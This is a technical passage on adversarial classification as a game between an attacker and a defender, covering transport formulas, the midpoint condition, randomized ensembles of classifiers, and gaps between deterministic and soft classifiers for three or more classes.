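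No attack can bring the total variation distance between the two classes below $D_\varepsilon$. If an attack leaves them at distance $\delta$, a share $1-\delta$ of each class ends up in the same places as an equal share of the other. Two points that each move by at most $\varepsilon$ to the same place started at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so pairing this overlapping mass gives a plan in which at most a share $\delta$ is matched with points more than $2\varepsilon$ away. So $\delta\ge D_\varepsilon$, and the attacker-first value is also $(1-D_\varepsilon)/2$. For the two bell curves, shifting each class by the full budget achieves the same minimum.

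### When one class is more common

Now let class 0 be $T$ times as common as class 1, with $T\ge1$. The attacker doesn't need partners for all of class 0, only for as much of it as there is of class 1. Pydi and Jog extended Strassen's theorem to two heaps of different sizes and obtained

$$\text{defender-first value}=\frac{1}{T+1}\Big[1-\inf_{q\,\le\,Tp_0}D_\varepsilon(q,p_1)\Big].$$

Here $q$ is any probability distribution that gives each set at most $T$ times its probability under $p_0$, so the attacker chooses which part of class 0 to use.

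For example, let class 0 have weight 1/2 at 0 and 1/4 at 10, let class 1 have weight 1/4 at 1, and let the budget be 1/2. Then $T=3$. The attacker can choose a $q$ that lies entirely at 0, within reach of class 1, so the infimum is 0 and the value is 1/4. The defender achieves this value by always answering class 0. If the attacker could not choose $q$, it would have to pair a third of class 1 with the point at 10, and the formula would give 1/6, which is too low.

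The proof of the extended theorem starts with finitely many points, where the pairing problem is a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints and a linear objective. The dual program assigns each point a number between 0 and 1, much like the probabilities of a soft classifier. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed solutions, where every number is 0 or 1. Such a solution describes a set of points, and so a deterministic classifier. The threshold identity expresses the same fact about two classes.

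To get from finite to continuous data, Pydi and Jog approximate each distribution by one on finitely many points and allow pairs to lie slightly more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. As the approximation improves, a subsequence of the optimal plans converges to a plan for the original distributions. The pairs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart form an open set, and the probability of an open set can't jump up in such a limit. The probability of these pairs under the limiting plan is therefore at most the limit of the corresponding probabilities for the approximations.

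### The midpoint property

The transport formula assumes that the attacker can bring two points together whenever they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. This is true if every two points have a midpoint, meaning a point at half their distance from each of them, because that midpoint is then within $\varepsilon$ of both. By the triangle inequality, no point is within $\varepsilon$ of two points that are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the attacker cannot bring those together. Every space whose distance comes from a norm, including Euclidean space, has such midpoints.

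Suppose instead that the input space has only two points, $u$ and $v$, which are $1.5\varepsilon$ apart. All of class 0 is at $u$, all of class 1 is at $v$, and the classes are equally likely. Since the points are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, $D_\varepsilon=0$ and the transport formula gives 1/2. But the attacker can't move any input, because the other point is more than $\varepsilon$ away. A classifier that assigns 0 to $u$ and 1 to $v$ therefore never makes an error, and both values of the game are 0 rather than the 1/2 given by the formula.

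Pydi and Jog state their formula for every complete separable metric space, including this two-point one. Their proof treats an expansion by $2\varepsilon$ as two successive expansions by $\varepsilon$. In the two-point space, expanding $\{u\}$ by $2\varepsilon$ adds $v$, but expanding it twice by $\varepsilon$ adds nothing. The formula therefore needs the midpoint property as an extra condition. This does not affect their theorems on the equality of the two values, because those theorems already assume the property outside Euclidean space.

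Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the problem by giving a pair of points a cost of 1 if the attacker can't move both to the same place, and 0 otherwise. In the two-point space this cost is 1, and the formula correctly gives $(1-1)/2=0$. Their version also covers attackers whose possible moves don't form a ball, as long as the set of moves for each input is closed and nonempty and doesn't suddenly shrink in the limit as the input changes.

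Digital images can cause the same problem, since pixel values come in whole steps. With a budget of 1.5 steps per pixel, two images that differ by 3 steps at one pixel are within twice the budget of each other. But the attacker can change each image by only 1 step at that pixel, so it can't make them identical.

Even when midpoints exist, a hard limit at $2\varepsilon$ makes the value of the game sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose two equally likely classes each lie at a single point. The value is 1/2 if the points are exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart, but 0 if they are any farther apart. Kim and Kwon note that under a hard budget the adversarial risk is not continuous in general, and that such a budget makes statistical guarantees harder to prove.

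### An equilibrium in Euclidean space

For any two classes in $\mathbb{R}^d$, in any proportion, Pydi and Jog prove that the two values are equal and that both players have optimal moves. The optimal attack and the optimal deterministic classifier form a pure equilibrium. (This doesn't conflict with the result of Pinot and colleagues that deterministic players have no equilibrium, because their attacker pays for its moves.)

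The proof looks at how much of a class the attacker can move into a region. If the class has distribution $\mu$, the largest share that it can move into $S$ is

$$v(S)=\mu(S^{+\varepsilon}).$$

This function is a capacity. It is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the whole space, and it never decreases when the set grows. It is continuous along growing sequences of sets and along shrinking sequences of closed sets. Unlike a probability, the capacity of a union of disjoint sets doesn't have to equal the sum of their capacities. For example, if all the mass of $\mu$ is at 0 and the budget is 1, then $v(\{-1\})=v(\{1\})=1$, but $v(\{-1,1\})$ is also 1.

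A capacity is 2-alternating if, for any two sets,

$$v(S\cup S')+v(S\cap S')\ \le\ v(S)+v(S').$$

Here this is easy to check. A point lies within $\varepsilon$ of $S\cup S'$ exactly when it lies within $\varepsilon$ of $S$ or of $S'$. A point within $\varepsilon$ of $S\cap S'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of both sets, but the reverse can fail, as with the sets $\{-1\}$ and $\{1\}$ and the point 0. Therefore

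$$v(S\cup S')=\mu(S^{+\varepsilon})+\mu(S'^{+\varepsilon})-\mu(S^{+\varepsilon}\cap S'^{+\varepsilon})\ \le\ v(S)+v(S')-v(S\cap S').$$

The defender needs this property to have an optimal classifier. Sets of regions are not compact in any convenient sense. Ever finer stripes of the two labels, for example, don't converge to a region but to a soft classifier that answers each label half the time. The 2-alternating property gives another way to build a limit. The adversarial risk of a region is a weighted sum of $v_0(S)$ and $v_1(S^c)$, where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$, so it satisfies the same inequality:

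$$R_\varepsilon(S\cup S')+R_\varepsilon(S\cap S')\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(S)+R_\varepsilon(S').$$

Suppose the risks of $S$ and $S'$ exceed the infimum by at most $\delta$ and $\delta'$. The risk of $S\cap S'$ is at least the infimum, so the risk of $S\cup S'$ exceeds the infimum by at most $\delta+\delta'$. Now we can choose regions $S_1,S_2,S_3,\dots$ such that the risk of each $S_n$ exceeds the infimum by at most $2^{-n}$. The risk of the union of all the regions from $S_n$ onwards then exceeds the infimum by at most $2^{1-n}$. These unions shrink as $n$ grows, and their intersection attains the infimum.

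The attacker's optimal move comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when the data don't quite follow the assumed distribution. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that a least favorable pair of distributions exists when 2-alternating capacities describe the uncertainty about two classes. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach on this pair equals the lowest worst-case error rate over all the distributions the capacities allow. In this game, the attacker can produce the pair within its budget. The Bayes error on the pair therefore equals the defender-first value, and an attacker who goes first can guarantee at least that error rate.

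The 2-alternating property matters here because one attack has to do the most harm to a whole family of regions. As errors on one class are weighted more heavily relative to errors on the other, the defender's best region grows or shrinks, so these regions are nested. With a 2-alternating capacity, a single distribution can put as much mass as possible into every region of a nested family at once. In the earlier threshold example, moving a − point to the highest value of $h$ was the best attack for every $t$. If the regions aren't nested, there may be no such distribution. In the example with all of $\mu$ at 0, the attacker can move everything to −1 or everything to 1, but not both.

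Because the pair works for the whole family, it doesn't depend on how common each class is. In the four-point example, suppose class A makes up 80% of the data instead of half, with the same proportions within each class. The same attack then puts 0.48 of class A and 0.04 of class B at 0.75, and 0.32 of class A and 0.16 of class B at 3.75. The Bayes error is $0.04+0.16=0.2$. This attack is still optimal, because a classifier that always predicts A has an adversarial risk of 0.2.

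In other spaces with the midpoint property, Pydi and Jog prove the equality using transport plans instead. They also show that an optimal attack exists when the classes are equally likely. Their theorems don't guarantee an optimal classifier there, but the argument with unions and intersections shows that one exists.

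## How large can the gap be for a limited set of deterministic classifiers?

In practice, the defender chooses from a limited set of classifiers, such as linear rules or networks of one architecture, and the two values of the game can then differ. The gap is how much mixtures of classifiers from the set improve on the best single one, and it can be anything from 0 to 1. Its size depends on how many classifiers the attacker can fool with the same move.

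### When a mixture beats every classifier in the set

Suppose the attacker can fool either of two classifiers at some data point, but has to move the point left for one and right for the other. If a fair coin flip decides which classifier is used, the attacker can only guess which one it faces, and it guesses wrong half the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match.

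They measure the effect as follows. For a mixture $\mu$ and a data point $(x,y)$, let $V(x,y)$ be the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool there with some allowed move. Let $S(x,y)$ be the largest share of the mixture that the attacker can fool with one and the same move. The matching penny gap at this point is

$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=V(x,y)-S(x,y).$$

Averaged over the data, $V$ gives the average adversarial risk of the classifiers in the mixture, and $S$ gives the adversarial risk of the mixture itself. Subtracting one from the other gives an exact identity for any number of classes:

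$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi_\mu(x,y)\big].$$

Despite its name, the matching penny gap is not the gap between the two values of the game. It compares a mixture with its average member, while the duality gap compares the best mixture with the best single classifier. A mixture beats every classifier in the set $\mathcal{F}$ exactly when

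$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi_\mu(x,y)\big]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(h)\big]-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{F}}R_\varepsilon(h).$$

The right-hand side is how much the defender loses by using classifiers that are worse than the best one. Mixing helps if the defender gains more than this from the attacker having to guess which classifier will be used.

The earlier game with $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ illustrates both sides of the inequality. Take the mixture with weights (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). At the input 0, the attacker can fool each of the three classifiers, but any one move fools at most half of the mixture, so the matching penny gap is 1/2. At the input 10, it can fool only $h_1$ and $h_2$, which together have weight 1/2, and each needs a different move, so the gap is 1/4. The average gap over the two inputs is 3/8. The average risk of the mixture's members is 3/4, which is 1/4 higher than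 the risk of $h_3$. The mixture's risk is therefore lower than that of $h_3$ by 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8.

### The two extremes

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which mixing classifiers lowers the risk from 1 to 0. All the data lie at the origin of the plane with the label 1. Each classifier has a straight boundary at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$ from the origin and outputs 0 on and beyond that boundary. The set contains one classifier for every direction.

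The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers by moving the data to the point where its boundary touches the circle of radius $\varepsilon$. But each boundary touches the circle at a different point. If the defender draws the direction uniformly at random, any move the attacker chooses before the draw has probability 0 of fooling the classifier drawn. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1 and the mixture has a risk of 0, so the gap is 1.

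This perfect score depends on the exact budget. With a budget 10% larger, one move fools all the classifiers within about 25 degrees of its direction, and the risk of the mixture rises to about 0.14. Doubling the original budget raises it to 1/3. Each classifier alone still has a risk of 1, so most of the gap remains.

At the other extreme are classifiers with parallel boundaries. Take any region, and let each classifier output 1 within its own distance $r$ of it and 0 elsewhere. The sets where the classifiers output 1 are nested, so moving a class 0 point into one set also moves it into every larger one, and moving a class 1 point out of one set also moves it out of every smaller one. The attacker therefore never has to choose which classifier to fool, so the matching penny gap is 0 everywhere and no mixture beats the best single classifier.

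### Linear rules in the plane

Linear rules fall between these extremes. The next example, also from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, has a budget of 1 and four data points. The first rule in the table assigns the label + where $0.825x_1+0.565x_2+0.537>0$, and the second is the same rule with the sign of $x_1$ reversed.

| Data point | Label | Probability | First rule | Second rule | Risk of a fair coin |
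|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | + | 1/2 | safe | safe | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | − | 1/6 | safe | wrong | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | − | 1/6 | wrong | safe | 1/2 |
| (0, −2) | − | 1/6 | attacker moves it up and right | attacker moves it up and left | 1/2 |

Each rule has an adversarial risk of 1/3, and the coin has a risk of 1/4. The difference comes entirely from the last point, where the matching penny gap is 1/2. No single move within the budget makes both rules misclassify this point, because the two rules both output + only at heights above −0.95, and the attacker can't raise the point above −1.

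No linear rule has a risk below 1/3. Failing to protect the + point gives a risk of at least 1/2. A rule that protects it can't also protect both upper − points, because it would then have to classify their midpoint (0, 1.1) as −, and the attacker can reach that midpoint from (0, 1).

That leaves one upper point together with the lower one. Write the rule as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$ with $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$. It protects a point if the score there has the right sign and an absolute value above 1. Protecting (0, 1) and (0, −2) therefore requires $w_2+b>1$ and $2w_2-b>1$, which add to give $w_2>2/3$. Protecting (−2.7, 1.1) as well would require $w_1>0.76$, but then $w_1^2+w_2^2$ would exceed 1. The same argument works for the upper point on the other side. So a linear rule protects at most one − point along with the + point, and the gap for linear rules is at least 1/12 on these data.

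A defender with curved or bent boundaries could avoid all errors under attack, because the + point is more than 2 away from every − point. For example, the defender could output + only in the wedge around the + point where both linear rules output +.

### A mixture of M classifiers

In the example with infinitely many directions, mixing removed all of the risk. A mixture of finitely many classifiers can't do that. If it contains $M$ classifiers, at least one of them has a weight of at least $1/M$. The attacker can ignore the others and use the best attack on that one, so

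$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)\;\ge\;\frac1M\,\min_{i}R_\varepsilon(h_i).$$

A mixture of $M$ classifiers therefore has at least $1/M$ times the risk of the best one, so the gap is at most $1-1/M$ times that risk.

For $M=2$, the half-line rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ reach this limit. If all the data is at 0 with the label −1 and the budget is 1, the attacker can fool $f_1$ by moving the data to −1 and $f_2$ by moving it to 1. Each classifier therefore has a risk of 1, which is the defender-first value. No move fools both, so choosing between them with a fair coin has a risk of 1/2, which is the attacker-first value. For larger $M$, any $M$ of the straight-boundary classifiers from the extreme example also reach the limit, because each has a risk of 1 and their even mixture has a risk of $1/M$.

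Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a sharper bound that uses the risks of all the members. Sort them so that $r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_M$. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)\;\ge\;\min_{k}\ \frac{r_k}{k}.$$

For a short proof, pick a level $t$ between 0 and 1 and let $n(t)$ be the number of classifiers with a weight above $t$. Among any $n$ classifiers, at least one has a risk of $r_n$ or more. So on a share of at least $r_{n(t)}$ of the data, the attacker can fool some classifier with a weight above $t$, and $S$ is then above $t$ too. Setting $r_0=0$ and integrating over $t$,

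$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\int_0^1\Pr[S>t]\,dt\;\ge\;\int_0^1 r_{n(t)}\,dt\;\ge\;\min_k\frac{r_k}{k}\int_0^1 n(t)\,dt.$$

The last integral is the sum of the weights, which is 1.

In the game with $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the sorted risks are 1/2, 1 and 1. The factor-$M$ bound gives 1/6, and the sharper bound gives 1/3, which is close to the true value of 3/8. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that no better bound is possible using only the individual risks.

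The bound also shows when adding weak classifiers can't help the defender. If one classifier has a risk of 0.2 and all the others have a risk of 1, the bound is the smaller of 0.2 and $1/M$, so no mixture of five or fewer classifiers can have a lower risk than the good classifier alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a classifier added to $m$ existing ones should have a risk at most $1+1/m$ times that of the previous one.

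For two classifiers, they give a complete answer. Let $r_1\le r_2$ be the classifiers' risks under attack, and let $p$ be the share of the data on which the attacker can fool each classifier, but not both with the same move. Choosing between the classifiers with a fair coin gives a risk of $(r_1+r_2-p)/2$, which is lower than either classifier's risk exactly when $p>r_2-r_1$. If the risks are 0.5 and 0.6, $p$ must be above 0.1, and at $p=0.2$ the coin flip gives a risk of 0.45.

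### Sets of two-class classifiers without a gap

With two classes, the two values are equal for every data distribution and every budget if the defender's set contains the threshold classifiers of all its own mixtures and the minimax theorem for mixtures applies. As the previous section showed, at least one threshold classifier of any mixture does as well as the mixture, so no mixture can do better than every classifier in the set.

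The threshold classifiers of a finite mixture are weighted votes, so each one's + region is a union of intersections of the mixture members' + regions. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that finite mixtures bring no benefit if the set of + regions is closed under unions and intersections.

Half-lines that all point the same way satisfy this. For example, the union or intersection of "above 1" and "above 3" is one of those two half-lines. The same holds for infinite mixtures, because the probability of the answer + never falls from left to right, so the points where it exceeds $t$ form another half-line.

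Half-lines that point both ways need not satisfy this condition. The + regions of $f_1$ and $f_2$ have an empty intersection, and their union is everything outside the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, but neither the intersection nor the union is in the set. If all the data are at 0 with the label −1, the classifier with the empty + region always answers −1 and makes no errors, but a defender limited to $f_1$ and $f_2$ cannot use it.

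Linear rules in the plane fail the condition for a similar reason, since the wedge in the earlier example is an intersection of two half-planes but not a half-plane. Networks of one architecture probably fail it too, because a weighted vote of five networks is itself a network, but usually a larger one.

A set that fails the condition can still have no gap on particular data. For example, if we add the two constant classifiers to $f_1$ and $f_2$, the resulting set still fails because it lacks the union of the two half-lines. But in the three-point game from the section on weak duality, both values for this set were 1/2.

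### Experiments with neural networks

Pinot and colleagues tested mixtures on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They used one step of boosting, which trains a new classifier to make up for the weaknesses of an existing one, and chose between the two networks at random. They compared this mixture with adversarial training, the standard defense, which trains a single network on attacked images. Under a gradient attack adapted to mixtures, they reported an accuracy of 0.55 for the mixture and 0.42 for adversarial training. Under a second attack, which measures distance differently, the accuracies were 0.53 and 0.35.

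Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested mixtures of this kind against a better attack on CIFAR-10 with five network architectures, and found them less accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network.

The earlier evaluation used an attack that follows the gradient of the mixture's average loss. This attack can miss errors when the classifiers are vulnerable to different perturbations. If the data is at 0 and the mixture picks $f_1$ or $f_2$ with probability 1/2 each, the two gradients point in opposite directions and cancel. An attack that starts at 0 never moves and finds no errors, although the true risk is 1/2. A random starting point solves the problem in this example, but in higher dimensions the average gradient can lead the attack between two error regions, so that it misses both.

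Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC attack goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the mixture. For each classifier, it adjusts the current perturbation towards fooling that classifier, and keeps the adjustment unless the mixture becomes more accurate.

The theory also casts doubt on the figure of 0.55. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the attacker could fool the second network on every image. Suppose the first network was no more robust than the adversarially trained one, so the attacker could fool it on at least 58% of the images. With the published weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the attacker can fool networks with a total weight of at least 0.9 on those images and at least 0.1 on the rest. The risk is then at least 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.564, so the accuracy is at most 0.436. If the two networks had equal weights, the accuracy still could not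 exceed 0.5.

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC to test BARRE, their method of training a mixture one network at a time. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. The mixtures contained four networks for ResNet-18 and five for the other architectures. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each defense classified correctly.

| Architecture | Data | One adversarially trained network | Mixture of independently trained networks | BARRE mixture |
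|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-10 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.11 |
| MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-100 | 23.45 | 25.74 | 27.53 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 24.15 | 26.73 | 26.93 |

BARRE's accuracy against one attack is between 2.8 and 5.4 percentage points higher than a single network's. Much of this gain comes from mixing alone, since a mixture of networks that differ only in their random starting weights gains between 2.0 and 3.8 points. A stronger attack could lower these accuracies.

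The gains are small compared with what the bounds permit. The single ResNet-20 has a risk of about 58% on CIFAR-10. If it is the best member of its mixture, the factor-$M$ bound allows five networks to reach a risk as low as 11.6%, but BARRE reaches only 52.65%. Dbouk and Shanbhag point to transferability, meaning that a move that fools one network often fools the others, which keeps the matching penny gap small.

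They also compared BARRE with MRBoost, a deterministic method that runs all the networks and adds up their scores. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, MRBoost reached 52.15% and BARRE 52.13%. Randomizing did not add robustness in this comparison, but BARRE's mixture runs only one network per image, so it needed about 1.1 billion arithmetic operations instead of 4.4 billion.

A mixture of classifiers is never worse than its worst member, because its risk is at most the members' average. Adding their scores, however, can give a classifier that is worse than all of them. In the three-point game with a budget of 0.4, adding the scores of $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives the classifier that always outputs −1, which has twice the risk of either.

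## Why can a gap remain with three or more classes?

When the defender can use any deterministic classifier, the gap disappears with two classes but can remain with three or more. Soft classifiers still close it, so the gap is how much the defender loses by not randomizing.

### Three points in a triangle

Three points, one from each of three classes, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane with sides of length 1.9. Each point has probability 1/3, and the attacker's budget is 1. The attacker can bring any two of the points together at the midpoint between them, which is 0.95 from each. It can't bring all three together, because the point whose largest distance to the corners is smallest is the center of the triangle, and that is $1.9/\sqrt3\approx1.097$ from each corner.

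A deterministic classifier can't protect two points that the attacker can bring together, so it can protect at most one of these three. Always answering class 1 protects one point, so the best deterministic risk is 2/3.

A soft classifier can do better. At a place the attacker can reach from only one data point, it gives that point's label with certainty. At a place the attacker can reach from two data points, it gives each of their labels with probability 1/2. No place can be reached from all three, so these two rules cover every place the attacker can reach. The correct label therefore always has probability at least 1/2, and the adversarial risk is 1/2.

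An attacker who goes first can guarantee the same error rate by splitting each point's mass evenly between the midpoints of the two adjacent sides. Each midpoint then holds 1/6 of the data from each of two classes, so every classifier errs on at least half of the data there. The attacker-first value is therefore 1/2, and the gap for deterministic classifiers is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

The defender can produce this soft classifier by tossing a fair coin between two deterministic classifiers. They agree except where the attacker can reach a place from two data points:

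| Place | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach of points 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Within reach of points 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Within reach of points 3 and 1 | 3 | 1 |

The attacker can fool either classifier on all three points, so each has a risk of 1, which is worse than always answering class 1. But the attacker has to move each point one way around the triangle to fool the first classifier and the other way to fool the second, so no single move fools both.

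The gap also depends on how common the classes are. If the most common class has probability $w$, the best deterministic risk is $1-w$. When $w < 1/2$, the soft risk is 1/2, so the gap is $1/2-w$. When $w \ge 1/2$, the attacker can pair all the other mass with the most common class, so the soft risk is also $1-w$ and the gap is zero.

With equal probabilities, changing the size of the triangle gives three cases:

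| Side length | Points that can meet | Best deterministic risk | Best soft risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ | All three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Above $\sqrt3$, up to 2 | Any two | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Above 2 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the attacker moves everything to the center, where the three labels are equally common and randomizing can't help. Shrinking the triangle therefore removes the gap by raising the attacker-first value, while the deterministic risk stays the same.

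Kim and Kwon give a similar example in which distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. The points are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the budget is 1. All three can meet at the origin, so the value is 2/3. If the third point moves left by any amount, it can no longer meet either of the others, and the value drops to 1/3.

### Where the two-class arguments break

For two classes, a random threshold $t$ turned a soft classifier into deterministic classifiers whose average risk equaled its own. To extend this naturally to more classes, for each input we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per label, in a fixed order, with each segment as long as its label's probability. The defender draws $t$ and answers with the label whose segment contains it, so each label still has the probability that the soft classifier gives it.

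With two labels, each segment has a fixed end, at 0 or 1, so the attacker's best destination is the same for every $t$. A third label adds a middle segment with no fixed end. In the triangle, the segment of label 2 runs from 1/2 to 1 at the places shared with point 1, and from 0 to 1/2 at the places shared with point 3. For every $t$, the resulting deterministic classifier misclassifies point 2 at one of these places. Points 1 and 3 are each safe for a different half of the values of $t$, so every one of these deterministic classifiers has a risk of 2/3, although the soft classifier has a risk of 1/2.

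The argument with flows and covers fails on the same example. The conflict graph is a triangle, and the attacker can pair 1/6 of the mass along each edge, for a total of 1/2. A vertex cover must contain at least two of the three points, which have a total mass of 2/3. The two numbers can differ because a triangle isn't bipartite.

A threshold of 1/2 is still useful, because at most one label can have a probability above 1/2. Take any soft classifier and let a deterministic one give that label wherever it exists, and any label elsewhere. The deterministic classifier fails only on data points where the attacker can push the probability of the correct label down to 1/2 or less. On those points, the soft classifier has an expected loss of at least 1/2. Therefore

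$$\text{best deterministic risk}\;\le\;2\times\text{best soft risk}.$$

The gap is then at most half the best deterministic risk. That risk is below 1 because the defender can always predict the most common class, so the gap is below 1/2. For limited sets of classifiers, the gap could be as large as 1.

### Protecting points as a packing problem

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) analyzes arbitrary finite data sets using a conflict hypergraph, whose hyperedges can each join any number of points. A set of points forms a hyperedge if the points all have different classes and the attacker can move them all to the same place. Each point on its own is also a hyperedge.

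For a given soft classifier, let $q_i$ be the lowest probability of the correct label anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of point $i$. If the point has weight $w_i$, the accuracy under attack is $\sum_i w_iq_i$. At a place that all the points of a hyperedge $e$ can reach, the probabilities of their labels add up to at most 1, so

$$\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\qquad\text{for every hyperedge }e.$$

Conversely, for any nonnegative numbers $q_i$ that satisfy these constraints, some classifier gives the correct label of each point $i$ probability at least $q_i$ wherever the adversary can move it. At each place, the classifier gives each label a probability equal to the largest $q_i$ among the points of that class within $\varepsilon$. These points have different classes and can all reach the same place, so they form a hyperedge, and its constraint ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Any remaining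 probability can go to any label.

The defender's problem is therefore to maximize $\sum_i w_iq_i$ under these constraints, which is a linear program called fractional set packing. If the classifier is deterministic, each $q_i$ must be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes ordinary set packing, which means finding the set of points with the largest total weight that contains at most one point from each hyperedge. The gap is the difference between the two maxima.

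In the dual program, the attacker divides the mass of every point among the hyperedges that contain it. Each member of a hyperedge $e$ contributes the same amount $z_e$, and the attacker moves these contributions to the same location. A classifier can be right about only one class there, so its accuracy is at most $\sum_e z_e$. The attacker minimizes this sum. By linear programming duality, the minimum equals the defender's maximum, so the two values of the game are equal for soft classifiers with any number of classes.

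### Five points in a ring

The triangle example can't occur under the maximum norm, where the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. This is the usual distance for attacks on images. A ball in this norm is a box, and if every pair of these boxes intersects, all of them share a point.

In each coordinate, every box projects to an interval. The interval with the largest left endpoint meets the interval with the smallest right endpoint, so the largest left endpoint is at most the smallest right endpoint. Any number between these two endpoints lies in all the intervals. Choosing such a number for each coordinate gives a single point that lies in every box.

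A gap is still possible. Let the budget be 1, and let five equally likely points, each from a different class, lie at (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 2). In the maximum norm, each point is 2 away from the next, and the last is 2 away from the first. All other pairs are at least 3 apart, so the conflict graph is a ring of five points.

- A deterministic classifier can protect two points that aren't neighbors, but any three points on the ring include two neighbors. Its best risk is 3/5.
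- A soft classifier can give both labels probability 1/2 wherever two neighbors can meet. Its risk is 1/2.
- An attacker who goes first sends half of each point's mass to the midpoint on either side. Five places then hold two classes in equal amounts, and every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2.

The gap is 1/10. Three classes are enough for this example. The labels can be 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 in order around the ring, because points that aren't neighbors are too far apart to meet, whatever their labels. Any budget of at least 1 and less than 1.5 gives the same values. Heredia and colleagues show that a five-point ring in the Euclidean plane has the same two risks.

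### Three structures that make a gap possible

A packing depends only on which pairs of points are in conflict, so the best deterministic risk depends only on the conflict graph. The soft risk also depends on whether groups of three or more points can meet. Heredia and colleagues use this difference to split the gap into two parts.

A clique is a set of points in which every two are in conflict. Let $H$ be the conflict hypergraph, and let $C$ be the hypergraph whose hyperedges are the largest cliques, those that no further point can join, whether or not their points can all meet. Write $\mathrm{FP}$ for the maximum of the fractional packing problem and $\mathrm{IP}$ for that of the ordinary one. Since $\mathrm{IP}(H)=\mathrm{IP}(C)$,

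$$\text{gap}=\big[\mathrm{FP}(H)-\mathrm{FP}(C)\big]+\big[\mathrm{FP}(C)-\mathrm{IP}(C)\big].$$

Neither part is ever negative. The first is zero if the points of every clique can meet at one place. The second is zero for all weights exactly when the conflict graph is perfect, a property with a known description in terms of forbidden patterns. A positive gap therefore requires at least one of the following:

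- a clique whose points can't all meet at one place, as in the triangle;
- an odd hole, which is a ring of five, seven or a larger odd number of points, each in conflict only with its two neighbors;
- an odd antihole, which is a ring of the same kind where each point is in conflict with every other point except its two neighbors.

A set of labeled points has a positive gap for some choice of weights if and only if it contains one of these structures. The conflict graph of two-class data is bipartite, so such data never contain them.

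Under the maximum norm, only holes and antiholes can cause a gap. Heredia and colleagues construct an antihole from seven points in seven dimensions. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, which leaves a risk of 5/7 if the points are equally likely. At most three points can all conflict with one another, so a soft classifier can protect every point with probability 1/3, for a risk of 2/3. The gap is therefore 1/21. For a hole of seven equally likely points, the deterministic risk is 4/7 and the soft risk is 1/2, so the gap is 1/14.

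Even when one of the three structures is present, there may be no gap for particular weights, as the triangle with one dominant class shows. Heredia and colleagues note that an algorithm can check for the structures in polynomial time. They also prove that deciding whether the gap is at least a given number is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely. They conjecture that the same is true of any exact test for a positive gap.

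### Gaps close to one half

The triangle example extends to $K$ classes. Point $i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 in the others, each of the $K$ points has its own class and the same weight, and distance is Euclidean. Any two points are $\sqrt2$ apart, so a budget of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ is enough to move any two to the same place. Bringing $m$ points together requires a budget of $\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$, which is already about 0.816 for three.

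Heredia and colleagues point out that a deterministic classifier can protect only one of the $K$ points, while a soft classifier can protect each with probability 1/2. The gap is therefore $1/2-1/K$, which is 0.4 for ten classes and 0.49 for a hundred. The factor-of-two bound above implies that the gap is less than 1/2 for every data set.

A larger budget reduces this gap. If the attacker can bring $m$ points together but not $m+1$, a soft classifier can protect each point with probability only $1/m$, and the gap is $1/m-1/K$. With ten classes, raising the budget to 0.82 reduces the gap from 0.4 ($m=2$) to about 0.23 ($m=3$).

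This construction needs a separate class for every point, and it doesn't work under the maximum norm. A second construction avoids both limitations by using conflict graphs without triangles. No three points can then be moved to the same location, so a soft classifier can protect every point with probability 1/2. The task is to find such a graph in which every conflict-free set of points is small.

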